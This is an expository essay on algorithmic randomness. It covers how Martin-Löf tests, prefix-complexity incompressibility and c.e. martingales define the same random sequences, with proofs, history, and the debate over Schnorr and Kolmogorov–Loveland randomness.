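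The prefix complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on a fixed universal prefix-free machine. Unlike C(x), K(x) can exceed the length n of x by a term that grows with log n, so the definition that failed with C can work with K. A sequence is incompressible if there is a constant c such that K(x) ≥ n-c for each of its initial segments x. Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that these sequences are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones, so almost every sequence is incompressible in this sense.

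Plain complexity still had some use for sequences. Franklin and Porter report Martin-Löf's later result that a sequence is random if C(x) ≥ n-c for infinitely many of its initial segments, rather than for all. He could not prove the converse, and much later Joseph Miller, and separately André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn, showed that it is false. I think this makes C look less like a mistake. C ignores where programs end, but it is still a good measure for strings of one fixed length, because their length gives no new information.

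### Unpredictability: no winning strategy

Ville's objection to von Mises concerned a gambler's winnings, which suggests another way to define randomness, in terms of betting. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2018) restates von Mises's condition as an unusual game. The player may run up any debt, bets the same amount each time, and wins only if her average gain per toss fails to approach zero. A gambler who slowly grows rich on Ville's sequence does not win this game, because her average gain still approaches zero.

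In Ville's game, the player starts with a fixed capital and may stake any part of it on either outcome, but she can't borrow. A correct guess wins as much as she staked. Von Mises had argued that no gambling system works against a collective, and Ville thought this principle should apply to players who choose how much to bet as well as when.

We can describe a strategy completely by the capital d(s) that the player has after each string s of outcomes. Since she gains from one outcome exactly what she would lose from the other, her present capital is always the average of her two possible next capitals:

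d(s) = (d(s0) + d(s1))/2

A function with this property and no negative values is a martingale. We can recover the bets from the function, because the amount staked on 1 after s is (d(s1) - d(s0))/2. A negative amount is a stake on 0.

For example, suppose a player starts with 1 and always stakes half her capital on 1. Then d(1) = 1.5 and d(0) = 0.5, and their average is 1. On the sequence 110110110…, every block of three terms multiplies her capital by 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125, so after 300 terms she has about 130,000 times what she started with. On the alternating sequence 101010…, the same strategy multiplies her capital by 0.75 every two terms, so it shrinks toward zero, but a player who expects the alternation can double her money at every term.

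A martingale succeeds on a sequence if its capital along the sequence is unbounded. Bienvenu and Shen explain that requiring the capital to tend to infinity makes no difference, because a player can set aside part of her winnings each time her stake doubles and keep playing with the rest. If the original strategy's capital is unbounded, she will do this infinitely often, and her savings will tend to infinity.

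Ville proved that any one martingale succeeds only on a null set, and that for any null set some martingale succeeds on all its members. A finite example shows why. Suppose the player lists 8 of the 1,024 binary strings of length 10. She can bet so that her capital is always 128 times the fraction of the strings still possible that are on her list. She starts with 128 × 8/1,024 = 1 and ends with 128 if the string is on her list and nothing if it isn't. In the other direction, no strategy can turn 1 into 128 with probability greater than 1/128, because the average capital would then be more than 1.

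Martingales are also easy to combine. A player with several strategies can give 1/2 of her capital to one, 1/4 to the next, 1/8 to the next, and so on, and her total is unbounded if any one of them succeeds. Ville could therefore use a single martingale in place of Wald's countable list of selection rules.

As with null sets, no sequence defeats every martingale, because for any particular sequence there is a player who happens to bet on exactly its terms. Ville left the choice of martingales open. Schnorr fixed it by requiring that they be effective, and he considered two ways of doing so:

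- A martingale is computable if a program can calculate d(s) for any s to any desired precision.
- A martingale is c.e. if a program can approximate d(s) from below, with rising estimates that come as close to d(s) as one likes, though nobody need ever know how close they are.

After seeing the string s, a player following the martingale d stakes half the difference between d(s1) and d(s0). She can calculate this amount if d is computable, but if d is only c.e., her approximations to both values may still rise, so she may never learn how much to stake or even on which outcome.

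C.e. martingales still arise naturally. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a sequence lands in a region U, and a program is gradually listing the strings that make up U. After outcomes s, the fair price of the bet is the fraction of sequences beginning with s that lie in U. That price is a martingale, and our estimate of it can only go up as the program lists more strings.

Schnorr proved that the Martin-Löf random sequences are exactly those on which no c.e. martingale succeeds. The sequences on which no computable martingale succeeds, now called computably random, form a larger class. Schnorr thought it better to require martingales to be computable. Franklin and Porter point out that there is a universal c.e. martingale, which succeeds wherever any other c.e. martingale does. There is no such universal martingale among the computable ones.

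No computable martingale can be universal. For any computable martingale, a program can construct a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, the term the player has bet against. If the bets are too close for the program to tell which is larger, it can choose either term, since the player gains almost nothing. The resulting sequence is computable, so another player can calculate its terms and win an unlimited amount by betting on them. This construction fails against a c.e. martingale because the program cannot compute which way the player is betting.

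### Which result led to which definition

The journal received the Russian original of Kolmogorov's *Three approaches to the definition of the concept “quantity of information”* (1965) on 9 January 1965. By then Martin-Löf was already working on the paper's central idea. Bienvenu and colleagues, who drew on interviews with several of the people involved, report that he had gone to Moscow to study with Kolmogorov in 1964 and heard about complexity that autumn from the mathematician Leonid Bassalygo. He tried to find sequences whose initial segments were all as complex as possible, but found that the complexity must drop again and again. He told Kolmogorov about this in March 1965, on a train to the Caucasus.

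Martin-Löf turned to null sets because a definition of randomness by complexity had broken down. He did not yet know the work of Wald, Church or Ville, but he had learned from reading Borel that a random sequence should avoid properties of probability zero. He realized that only countably many null sets can be constructed effectively. Over the following academic year, in Sweden, he worked out the definition by tests that replaced the earlier one, and *Information and Control* received his article on 1 April 1966.

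Later that month Martin-Löf lectured on his results at Erlangen in Germany, and Schnorr learned of the subject from the notes. Around 1970 Schnorr used martingales, which Ville had proposed thirty years earlier as a correction to von Mises, to restate Martin-Löf's definition and, in his view, improve it. He published a book on them in 1971. He had never read Ville's book and knew of martingales only indirectly.

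Complexity was repaired last, first with monotone machines and later with prefix-free programs. On a monotone machine, extending a program can only extend its output. By 1971 or 1972, Levin and Schnorr had each realized that this requirement removes the drops in complexity. For a random sequence, the monotone complexity of the first n bits stays within a constant of n. Schnorr presented such a result at a conference in Denver in May 1972, and Levin published a similar one in 1973.

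Levin included a form of prefix complexity in his 1971 thesis, which the examiners in Novosibirsk rejected with a reference to his "unclear political position". He expected to lose the right to publish and rushed several very short papers into print without proofs. The first published definition appeared in one of these and in a 1974 paper by the Hungarian mathematician Peter Gács, who credited the idea to Levin. Chaitin arrived at prefix complexity independently during a stay at IBM in 1974 and published it in 1975. He proposed that a sequence is random if K(x) never falls more than a constant below the length of x, where x is any initial segment of the sequence. Schnorr, who was refereeing the paper, told him that these were the sequences Martin-Löf had defined nine years earlier.

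## Why the three accounts pick out the same sequences

Schnorr could recognise that Chaitin's definition picks out Martin-Löf's sequences because any regularity that a test detects also allows a shorter program and lets a gambler make money, to nearly the same degree.

### One string measured three ways

Take a string of 1,000 bits, 750 of which are 1s. A fair coin gives that many 1s or more with probability at most 2^-189. (The exact figure is about 2^-193.)

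We can describe the string briefly by giving the number of 1s it has and then its place in an ordered list of all 1,000-bit strings with that many 1s. The number of 1s is between 0 and 1,000, so it takes 10 bits. About 2^806.2 strings have exactly 750 1s, so the place in the list takes 807 bits. The string therefore has a program of 817 bits plus a constant for the instructions that decode it. Leaving the constant aside, the program is 183 bits shorter than the string.

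Finally, suppose a gambler stakes half her capital on 1 at every toss. Each 1 multiplies her capital by 1.5 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.5. The order makes no difference, so after 750 1s and 250 0s she has 1.5^750 × 0.5^250, or about 2^189, times her starting capital.

The figures are close because each of them measures the same quantity, which depends on the entropy of a coin that lands 1 three times in four. The entropy of a coin that lands 1 with probability p is H(p) = -p log p - (1-p) log(1-p), with logarithms to base 2. It is the average number of bits per toss that an efficient code needs to record the results. H(0.75) is about 0.811, which leaves 1 - H(0.75), or about 0.189 bits per toss:

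- Of the 2^n strings of length n, roughly 2^(0.811n) have 1s in three places out of four. They make up a fraction of about 2^(-0.189n), which is roughly the chance of getting one of them.
- A place in a list of 2^(0.811n) strings takes 0.811n bits to write, and that is 0.189n bits fewer than the string itself.
- The logarithm of the gambler's capital grows on average by 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5 per toss. Since 1.5 is 2 × 0.75 and 0.5 is 2 × 0.25, this equals 1 + 0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25, which is 1 - H(0.75).

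The remaining differences grow only with the logarithm of the length. At 1,000 tosses, the exact probability and the code each differ from the gambler's figure by about 5 bits, in opposite directions. At a million tosses with the same share of 1s, the gambler's figure would be 188,722 bits, and each would differ from it by about 10 bits.

Most of the gap between the code and the gambler arises because she bet as if she expected three 1s in four, whereas the code used 10 bits to state the number of 1s. To remove this difference, suppose she divides her capital equally among 1,001 strategies, one for each possible number of 1s. The strategy for 750 bets only on the N strings with exactly 750 1s, and multiplies its money by 2^1000/N if one of them comes up. It began with 1/1,001 of her capital, so she ends with 2^1000/(1,001 × N), or about 2^183.8, times what she started with. Before rounding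 up to whole bits, the code has length log(1,001 × N), so it saves 183.8 bits.

A code of length L for a string of n bits corresponds to a betting strategy that turns a starting capital of 1 into 2^(n-L) on that string. Betting is also directly linked to probability. A gambler's average capital over all strings stays at 1, so at most one string in 2^183 can raise her capital to 2^183 or more.

### From a failed test to a short program

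By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, an infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when it is incompressible, meaning that there is a constant c such that K of the first n bits is at least n-c for every n. The proof below follows *Calibrating Randomness*, by Downey, Hirschfeldt and colleagues, and begins with sequences that fail a test.

The proof needs a way to construct short programs for chosen strings. By Kraft's inequality, if each program of length d on a prefix-free machine is given weight 2^-d, the weights add up to at most 1. The machine existence theorem, also called the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, is a converse. Suppose a program lists requests, each for a program of length d that prints a string x, and the weights 2^-d of all the requests add up to at most 1. Then some prefix-free machine satisfies every request. A universal machine can imitate that machine by adding a fixed number of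 bits to each program, so K(x) is at most d plus a constant that is the same for every request.

Assigning programs is difficult because the requests arrive one at a time and the machine can't take back a program it has already assigned. Suppose the first two requests are for programs of length 2, and the machine assigns 00 and 10. If the next request is for length 1, half the allowance is still free, but it is split between the strings beginning with 01 and those beginning with 11, so neither 0 nor 1 is available.

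Joseph Miller's way of organising the proof avoids this by never leaving two free pieces of the same size. If a free piece of exactly the requested size exists, we use it. Otherwise we take the smallest free piece that is larger, cut the requested size from it, and keep the remainder as pieces of different sizes. For requests of lengths 2, 3, 1 and 3, this gives:

| Length requested | Program assigned | Pieces still free |
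|---|---|---|
| 2 | 00 | 01 and 1 |
| 3 | 010 | 011 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | none |

There is always a free piece large enough for the request. If every free piece were smaller than the requested 2^-d, their sizes would be different powers of 1/2 below 2^-d, which add up to less than 2^-d. The request would then exceed the allowance, contrary to our assumption.

Downey and colleagues report that Chaitin credited the theorem to Nicholas Pippenger, but that according to Gács it had already appeared in Levin's dissertation and was implicit in a paper by Schnorr.

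Now let X be a sequence that fails the universal test, so that X lies in every region U_n. For each k, a program can list strings that make up U_2k so that no string on the list is the beginning of another. For each string x on this list, we request a program for x that is k bits shorter than x.

The string x, of length n, contributes 2^-n to the measure of U_2k, and a request for a program k bits shorter than x has weight 2^k × 2^-n. Since U_2k has measure at most 2^-2k, the requests for level k have total weight at most 2^k × 2^-2k = 2^-k. The total over all levels is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the machine existence theorem applies. X has an initial segment in every U_2k, so for every k some program describes an initial segment of X using k fewer bits than the segment's length, up to a constant that does not depend on k. Therefore no c satisfies the condition in the Levin–Schnorr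 theorem.

The proof saves only k bits on strings in region 2k because saving 2k bits would exceed the allowance. In the earlier example of sequences with a 0 in every even place, an initial segment of length 2i has i free bits. There are 2^i such segments, and programs of length i for all of them would use up the entire allowance for that one value of i. A program must also indicate i, which takes about 2 log i bits. In general, a string in region k + 2 log k can have a program about k bits shorter than itself. The allowance used is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite.

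### From a short program to a failed test

In the other direction, let R_k be the set of sequences with an initial segment that some program at least k bits shorter can output. These sets form a Martin-Löf test.

A program can list the strings that define R_k by running all prefix-free programs in parallel and recording each output that is at least k bits longer than the program that produced it. This works even though K is not computable, because the procedure never has to show that a string has no short program.

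To bound the measure of R_k, we can take the listed strings that don't begin with a shorter listed string. Their regions do not overlap, and together they cover R_k. Each such string x of length n has a program p of length at most n-k, so the measure of its region, 2^-n, is at most 2^-k times the share that p takes up. Different strings have different programs, and by Kraft's inequality the programs' shares add up to at most 1, so R_k has measure at most 2^-k. If the savings on a sequence's initial segments are unbounded, the sequence lies in every R_k and fails the test. This completes the proof of the Levin–Schnorr theorem.

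Every nonrandom sequence has initial segments that can be compressed by arbitrarily many bits, so the regions R_k also form a universal test. A single criterion, how far a program can shorten the data, therefore replaces the list of statistical tests.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács 2021) retells an example of Levin's in which a ruling party wins slightly over 99 percent of the vote in 30 consecutive elections, and in every second election the next digit of its share matches a digit of π. If the government claims that these digits arose by chance, it should accept any bet at the corresponding odds. A bet of 1 on the digits of π in those 15 places would pay 10^15, but nobody would have thought to place it before the elections.

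Someone could instead have placed a bet that pays 10^n × 2^-K(x) on each possible row x of n digits. Here n is the known number of elections, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given n as input. Each row has probability 10^-n, so the average payment is the sum of 2^-K(x) over all rows, which is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. On the suspicious row, this bet pays at least a fixed fraction of 10^(n/2), though its definition doesn't involve π.

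The fraction depends on the length of a program for the digits of π. This length matters a great deal for 30 elections, because 10^15 is about 2^50 and a program of more than 50 bits would cancel the winnings. For longer runs of elections, the length would make little difference.

### From a winning strategy to a failed test

Schnorr's theorem is the corresponding result for betting, and it states that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when the capital of every c.e. martingale stays bounded on it. One half of the proof turns a martingale that succeeds on a sequence into a test that the sequence fails.

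The proof rests on Ville's inequality. If a player starts with 1 and never goes into debt, the probability that her capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. The earlier argument about averages gave this bound for her capital at one fixed time. To extend it to all times, suppose she stops betting as soon as her capital reaches C. Stopping means betting nothing, so her average capital after N tosses is still 1. Her capital is never negative, and it is at least C in every run where she reached C by then, so the probability of such runs is at most 1/C. This bound is the same for every N, so it holds for the whole infinite game.

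Take a c.e. martingale d that starts with capital 1, and let V_m be the set of sequences on which its capital ever exceeds 2^m. Ville's inequality bounds the measure of V_m by 2^-m. A program can list the strings x with d(x) > 2^m, which define V_m, because it can approximate each d(x) from below. Once an approximation exceeds 2^m, all later ones do too, so the program can put x on the list. The sets V_m therefore form a Martin-Löf test, and any sequence on which the capital of d is unbounded lies in all of them.

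Approximating the player's capital from below is enough here, because the test requires only a list of the moments at which that capital passes a threshold.

### From a failed test to a winning strategy

For the other half, start with a Martin-Löf test U_1, U_2, U_3, and so on. For each i, let d_i be the c.e. martingale defined earlier, the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if the sequence lands in U_i. It starts at the measure of U_i, which is at most 2^-i. On a sequence in U_i, it reaches 1 once the initial segment is long enough to guarantee that the sequence is in U_i.

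The player places all these bets at once, so her capital is d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + …. Her starting capital is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and a program can approximate the sum from below because it can approximate each term from below. On a sequence that lies in every region, each of her bets eventually reaches 1, so her capital grows past any number and the martingale succeeds.

This method makes money slowly on the sequences with a 0 in every even place. Let U_i contain the sequences whose first 2i terms fit this pattern. After 40 terms, the bets on U_1 to U_20 have each reached 1 and the remaining bets are worth 1 in total, so the player has 21. A player who staked everything on 0 at each even place would have 2^20, which is over a million.

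The player can do better by putting more money into the less likely regions. If she buys 2^k units of the bet on U_2k for each k, her total cost is again at most 1, and after the same 40 terms she has 3,070. The same calculation kept the requests within their allowance in the proof with programs, with program space in place of money.

Programs can also be turned directly into bets, by a construction that Downey and colleagues attribute to André Nies. The player opens an account for every string x and puts 2^-K(x) into it. By Kraft's inequality, these deposits total at most 1. She bets each account's entire balance on the next bit of its string until the string is complete, and then stops. If x has length n and the sequence begins with x, the account grows to 2^(n-K(x)). So if some program describes an initial segment in 40 fewer bits than its length, the account for that segment alone reaches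 at least 2^40.

Nies's strategy leads to a sharper result than the Levin–Schnorr theorem. On a random sequence the player's capital stays bounded, so the final values of the accounts for all its initial segments have a finite sum. These values, 2^(n-K), must then shrink to zero, so K − n tends to infinity. Chaitin had already proved this, and Joseph Miller and Liang Yu proved the stronger statement that the sum is finite. Since K falls below the length by arbitrarily large amounts on every nonrandom sequence, K cannot stay within a constant of the length for all initial segments of any sequence.

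### What the proofs have in common

All these constructions distribute a limited amount of weight, and in each case a program can approximate the weights from below:

- For programs, the weight of a string x is 2^-K(x). It rises whenever someone finds a shorter program for x, and the weights of all strings add up to at most 1.
- For a martingale that starts with 1, the weight of a string x of length n is the player's capital after x multiplied by 2^-n. The weights of all strings of a given length add up to her starting capital.
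- For a test, the weight is the measure of the regions. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures*, put this in a convenient form. They give each sequence a score, and count 1 for every region U_i that contains it. The average score over all sequences is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, but a sequence that lies in every region has an infinite score.

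In the fair-coin case, converting one kind of weighting into another mostly means multiplying or dividing by 2^-n, the probability of a string of length n. Multiplying keeps the total bounded and preserves approximation from below, since 2^-n is computable.

The weighting 2^-K(x) is the largest, up to a constant factor, of all weightings of strings that a program can approximate from below and whose total is at most 1. For any such weighting f, the machine existence theorem lets us request a program of length about -log f(x) for each x, so f(x) is at most a constant times 2^-K(x). There is also a largest score for sequences, up to a constant factor, and the proof resembles Martin-Löf's construction of the universal test.

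Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues then prove a quantitative version of the Levin–Schnorr theorem. Up to a constant factor, the largest score of a sequence equals the largest value of 2^(n-K) over its initial segments. In logarithms, the strength of the evidence against randomness equals the greatest number of bits, n-K, that a program can save on an initial segment, up to an additive constant. They also show that checking initial segments of lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or of any other computable series of lengths, is enough.

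A less obvious consequence is that rearranging a sequence's terms in a computable way, for example by swapping each odd-numbered term with the one after it, changes the largest saving by at most a constant that depends only on the rearrangement. This holds even though a rearrangement may mix early terms with very late ones, so the new initial segments can be quite different strings. Fair tosses remain fair when reordered, so the scores cannot change much, and the formula gives the corresponding result for programs. According to the 2011 paper, nobody knew a proof that dealt with programs directly.

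The same authors also describe this as a game. Alice chooses an infinite sequence and Bob, without seeing it, chooses a string. If Alice's sequence begins with Bob's string, she pays him 2^n, where n is the length of the string. If Alice chooses her sequence by tossing a fair coin, she loses 1 on average whatever string Bob picks. Suppose Bob picks each string x with probability 2^-K(x) and makes no move with the remaining probability. His expected winnings are then infinite exactly when Alice's sequence is not random.

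### How much the conversions cost

The constants make the agreement precise for infinite sequences, but some conversions lose more than a constant. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues show that the levels of a Martin-Löf test and the scores with a bounded average can differ by up to about 2 log d at a level of d bits, plus a constant. For example, a sequence that the universal Martin-Löf test excludes down to level 1,000 has a score of at least about 2^980, ignoring the constant. The 2 log d term is the same as the 2 log k that a program needed to indicate its level. The difference is small, and it is finite whenever d is finite, so it never affects whether a sequence is random.

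Martingales need a similar adjustment. Downey and colleagues point out that no c.e. martingale, not even a universal one, always has at least a fixed fraction of every other one's capital. A strategy with this property exists if we also allow supermartingales, which let the player throw money away. Schnorr's theorem holds for supermartingales too.

Supermartingales bring betting and compression closest together. Levin's semimeasures give each string x a weight at least as large as the combined weight of x0 and x1. As Bienvenu and Shen explain, dividing the weight of each string of length n by 2^-n gives a supermartingale. Levin proved that there is a largest c.e. semimeasure, M. Up to a constant factor, M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with random bits prints an output beginning with x. *Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) uses -log M(x), the a priori complexity of x, alongside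 K to measure incompressibility. If x has length n, the best c.e. supermartingale has a capital of 2^n × M(x) after x. The logarithm of this capital is n minus the a priori complexity of x, which is the number of bits saved by compression. So, for this version of complexity, a sequence's prefixes cannot be compressed much exactly when no gambler can win much by betting on the sequence.

The three accounts often still agree when their definitions are restricted further, because the conversions between them preserve the restriction. In *Kobayashi compressibility*, Barmpalias and Downey (2016) consider nonrandom sequences that fail a test by a computable deadline, meaning that for some computable function g and every i, the first g(i) bits are enough to place the sequence in region i of the test. They prove that these are the same sequences on which, for some computable g, a c.e. martingale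 reaches a capital of i by toss g(i) for every i. They are also the same sequences for which, for some computable g and every i, a program shortens the first g(i) bits by i. The sequences with no such deadline form a larger class than the Martin-Löf random sequences, but the three accounts still agree on it.

Schnorr proved that tests and martingales are equivalent for the fair coin, and Levin extended the result to other exact forecasts. De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023), in *Randomness and Imprecision*, extend it to forecasts that give only a range, such as a chance of rain between 30 and 40 percent. This took new work because the usual proofs add the expected values of separate bets, and with ranges that sum can differ from the expected value of the bets together. The equivalence holds under conditions on how the forecasts are computed and how extreme they may be.

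The conversion from tests to bets fails if the player must be able to calculate her capital, because there is no general way to tell how much more of a region a program will list. This allows Schnorr's class of computably random sequences to be larger.

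## Does the agreement show that the definition is right?

Schnorr proved that Martin-Löf's tests and c.e. martingales exclude the same sequences, and he took this as a reason to reject Martin-Löf's definition. He objected that a random sequence should not have to defeat strategies that nobody can carry out. Others see the same theorem, along with the one about compression, as strong evidence that Martin-Löf found the right definition. The two sides disagree about what we can conclude when several precise definitions of a vague idea pick out the same objects.

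### The Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis

The Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis is the claim that Martin-Löf randomness captures the intuitive notion of a random sequence. In *The Martin-Löf Thesis*, Delahaye (2011) credits the theory of computation with identifying the mathematical notion of a random sequence.

This claim is modeled on the Church–Turing thesis, that the functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules are exactly those a program can compute. Nobody can prove such a claim in the ordinary way, because one of the two ideas it equates is informal, but the evidence is good. In the 1930s Church defined the computable functions by rules for rewriting formulas, and Turing by the steps of an idealized clerk with a paper tape. Both definitions give the same functions, and so does every general-purpose programming language developed since.

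Supporters of the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis argue in the same way. Passing tests, resisting compression and defeating gamblers look like different properties, but they define the same class of sequences. Supporters say the obvious explanation is that people started from different features of a vague idea and were all describing the same thing. Bienvenu, Delle Rose and Steifer (2021), in *Probabilistic vs Deterministic Gamblers*, add a reason that doesn't depend on this agreement, which is that Martin-Löf random sequences have most of the properties one would expect of random sequences.

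### Schnorr's objection

A player who follows a c.e. martingale may never learn how much to stake, or on which outcome. Schnorr wanted a sequence to count as nonrandom only if there is "an effective process in which this failure becomes evident", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. If we require only that the player can calculate her bets, we get computable randomness. Schnorr thought her success should also be noticeable, since her capital can grow without limit but too slowly for anyone to detect.

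Let h be a computable function that never decreases and grows without bound, such as the number of digits in n. A computable martingale wins on a sequence at a computable rate if, for some such h, its capital after n terms is at least h(n) for infinitely many n. A sequence is Schnorr random if no computable martingale wins on it at a computable rate.

Schnorr's definition also has a version with tests. A Schnorr test is a Martin-Löf test for which a program can calculate the measure of each region U_i to any precision. Suppose a program has so far listed strings covering 0.2400 of all sequences, and we have calculated that the whole region has measure between 0.2400 and 0.2401. Then we know the fair price of a bet on the region to within 0.0001. If we knew only that the measure was at most 0.25, the program might still add strings of measure 0.01, which would raise the price by 0.01. So Schnorr's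 condition lets us turn tests into bets that a player can place.

The notions in this dispute form a series, and each class below contains the one above it:

| A sequence is | if it defeats |
|---|---|
| Martin-Löf random | every c.e. martingale |
| Kolmogorov–Loveland random | every computable player, including those who choose which term to bet on next |
| partial computably random | every program that bets on the terms in order, including programs that get stuck on some other sequences |
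| computably random | every computable martingale |
| Schnorr random | every computable martingale, except that slow wins do not count |

Almost every sequence is random in all five senses, so the disputed sequences form a null set. Suppose X is not Martin-Löf random. Then at each level n of the universal test, the program eventually lists a string that X begins with. Let t(n) be the number of steps this takes. Suppose also that some computable function f satisfies f(n) ≥ t(n) for infinitely many n. Let D_n be the part of the n-th region that the program lists within f(n) steps. We can calculate each D_n in full, its measure is at most 2^-n, and X lies in infinitely many of them. X is therefore not even Schnorr random, by a standard characterization that Bienvenu, Delle Rose and Steifer use.

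So if a sequence is Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random, its waiting times t(n) eventually exceed every computable function. Nies, Stephan and Terwijn proved the closely related theorem that a sequence can compute a disputed sequence (one that is computably random but not Martin-Löf random) if and only if it can compute a function that outgrows every computable function. Schnorr has a point, because nobody could set a deadline for finding the flaw in such a sequence. But a sequence that encodes such waiting times carries a great deal of information, which makes it an odd example of randomness.

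The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to Schnorr's own definition. One is that there is no universal Schnorr test, for much the same reason that there is no universal computable martingale. Given any Schnorr test, a program that can calculate its measures can build a sequence that passes it. No computable sequence is Schnorr random, so that test can't be universal. Schnorr could accept this, since it follows from his demand that tests be calculable. The lack of a universal test makes the theory less convenient but doesn't show that the theory classifies any sequence wrongly.

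The next objection is that a theorem of van Lambalgen's fails for Schnorr randomness. The theorem concerns a sequence made by interleaving two others, with A supplying the odd-numbered terms and B the even-numbered ones. The combined sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when A is random and B is random relative to A, which means that B passes even the tests that can use A. We expect this of fair tosses, since knowing half of them doesn't help predict the rest. But in some Schnorr random sequences, one can compute the even-numbered terms from the odd-numbered ones and vice versa. A player who bets in order can't exploit this because the terms she needs arrive too late. Mathematicians have since recovered the theorem for Schnorr randomness by requiring that a test that uses A remain a valid Schnorr test when any other sequence replaces A. This is a reasonable reply, since Schnorr would hardly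 accept the usual, looser way of using A.

I find the remaining objection more damaging. Some Schnorr random sequences are not random even in Church's sense, which means that a computable rule selects a subsequence with the wrong frequency of 1s. Suppose the frequency is two-thirds. A player who stakes half her capital on 1 at each selected term becomes arbitrarily rich. Her capital can grow too slowly to meet Schnorr's condition only if the rule selects terms so rarely that their number eventually falls below every computable function that grows without bound. But von Mises required that gambling systems fail, however slowly they might win, and this player's system works. The objection doesn't affect computable randomness, because betting according to a computable rule is a computable strategy. It therefore counts against Schnorr's condition on speed but not against his complaint about unplayable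 strategies.

### Betting on the terms in any order

That complaint would lose its force if playable strategies could do everything that c.e. martingales do. The best candidates are strategies that can examine the terms in any order. A player using one might look at term 50 without betting and use what she learns to bet on term 3. All her choices must be computable. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random if no such player succeeds on it. Every Martin-Löf random sequence has this property, but whether the converse holds remained open for decades. *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012) called this a difficult open question and reported that the two notions were commonly expected to differ.

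A player who can choose the order in which she reads the terms can use one half of a sequence to set a time limit for betting on the other. Suppose that the odd-numbered terms of X form a nonrandom sequence, and that the even-numbered terms do too. One of these halves takes at least as long as the other to show up on the program's list at infinitely many levels. Roughly speaking, the player can read this slower half without betting until it shows up, and then bet that the other half lies in the part of the region that the program has listed by that time. She doesn't know which half is slower, but there is a strategy for each case. Merkle, Miller and colleagues used this in 2006 to prove that however a program divides a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence in two, at least one half is Martin-Löf random.

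Liu and Meng (2026) claim to have proved that the two notions differ, in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*. Their idea is easiest to see with three fair tosses, conditioned on the number of 1s being even. Anyone who has read all three can check the condition. Any two of the tosses are independent and fair, but they determine the third. A player can therefore double her money on the last toss if she knows which three belong together before she reads it.

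Liu and Meng hide many such conditions in very large pools of terms. For a number r, they take a pool of r^8 places and a computable list of r^24 candidates. Each candidate consists of r² places in the pool and r independent equations, each fixing whether a certain sum of terms is even or odd. They then choose one candidate and require the sequence to satisfy its equations. With r = 1,000, the pool has 10^24 places, the chosen candidate uses a million of them, and fair tosses satisfy its equations with probability 2^-1000. A program can specify the candidate in about 240 bits, plus a part whose length does not grow with r. Listing whether each sum is even or odd would take another 1,000 bits, so Liu and Meng have the program calculate it.

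These short descriptions are enough for a Martin-Löf test. For each program of length d that describes a system of at least 2d + m + 1 equations, the region U_m includes every sequence that satisfies the system. There are 2^d programs of length d, so together they add at most 2^-(d+m+1) to the measure of U_m, and the total over all lengths is at most 2^-m. The test can include every candidate, so constructing it doesn't require identifying the one Liu and Meng chose.

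A player does have to find out while there is still something left to bet on. Liu and Meng first show that we may limit her stakes, without changing where she succeeds, so that the squares of the fractions of her capital that she stakes add up to at most 1/2. For r = 1,000, the fractions she stakes across the whole pool then add up to at most about 7 × 10^11. Each place belongs to at most two in 10^18 of the candidates, so on average over the candidates, the fractions she stakes on a block add up to less than two millionths. Liu and Meng can choose a candidate that works against the first player on their list, then another that works against the first two, and so on. The total that each player stakes on terms she could have predicted stays finite, and so does her capital.

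Liu and Meng developed the proof with help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and take responsibility for its contents. The proof is in a preprint from November 2026, and other specialists need to check it before we can consider the question settled.

If the two notions had been equal, Schnorr's complaint would have failed, because computable betting strategies would exclude exactly the sequences that Martin-Löf's definition excludes. If Liu and Meng are right, Martin-Löf's definition excludes some sequences that no computable player can exploit, whatever order she bets in. This supports Schnorr's complaint if randomness means unpredictability. But each block of these sequences satisfies more than twice as many independent equations as there are bits in the program that describes the equations. A statistician who had the program before the tosses would confidently reject the hypothesis that the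 coin is fair, so it is hard to call these sequences typical.

A result from the previous month is less favourable to Schnorr. Petrović (2026), in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, rewrites a sequence so that the place of each term depends on the terms before it. The first term goes in place 1, the second in place 2 or 3, the third in one of places 4 to 7, and so on. A sequence that begins with 101 puts 1 in place 1, 0 in place 3 and 1 in place 5. The other places may hold anything. Petrović constructs two computable players who choose the order of their bets, and whenever the original sequence is not Martin-Löf random, at least one of them wins on every rewritten version. He also proves that no computable rewriting of this kind works for programs that bet on the terms in order.

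Petrović concludes that his theorem goes against Schnorr's objection, since it characterizes Martin-Löf randomness without any c.e. martingale. I think it answers only part of the objection. The players in his theorem can look at later terms of the sequence before betting on earlier ones, so the whole sequence must exist in advance. A roulette player cannot look at spin 50 before she bets on spin 3.

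Together the two results also count against Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness as a rival definition. Every computable player fails on a sequence of Liu and Meng's kind, but after Petrović's rewriting one of two particular players wins. Whether a sequence is random in this sense would then depend on how we write it down. The 2012 paper on computable probability spaces supports this conclusion by showing that if Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness did not depend on the choice of representation, it would equal Martin-Löf randomness.

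### Pluralism and the theorems of analysis

A pluralist holds that several of these definitions are legitimate and none is the correct one. The best support for this view comes from theorems about almost all numbers. Henri Lebesgue proved that a function of bounded variation, meaning one whose ups and downs have a finite total, has a derivative at almost every point. We can then ask at exactly which points every such function that a program can compute has a derivative.

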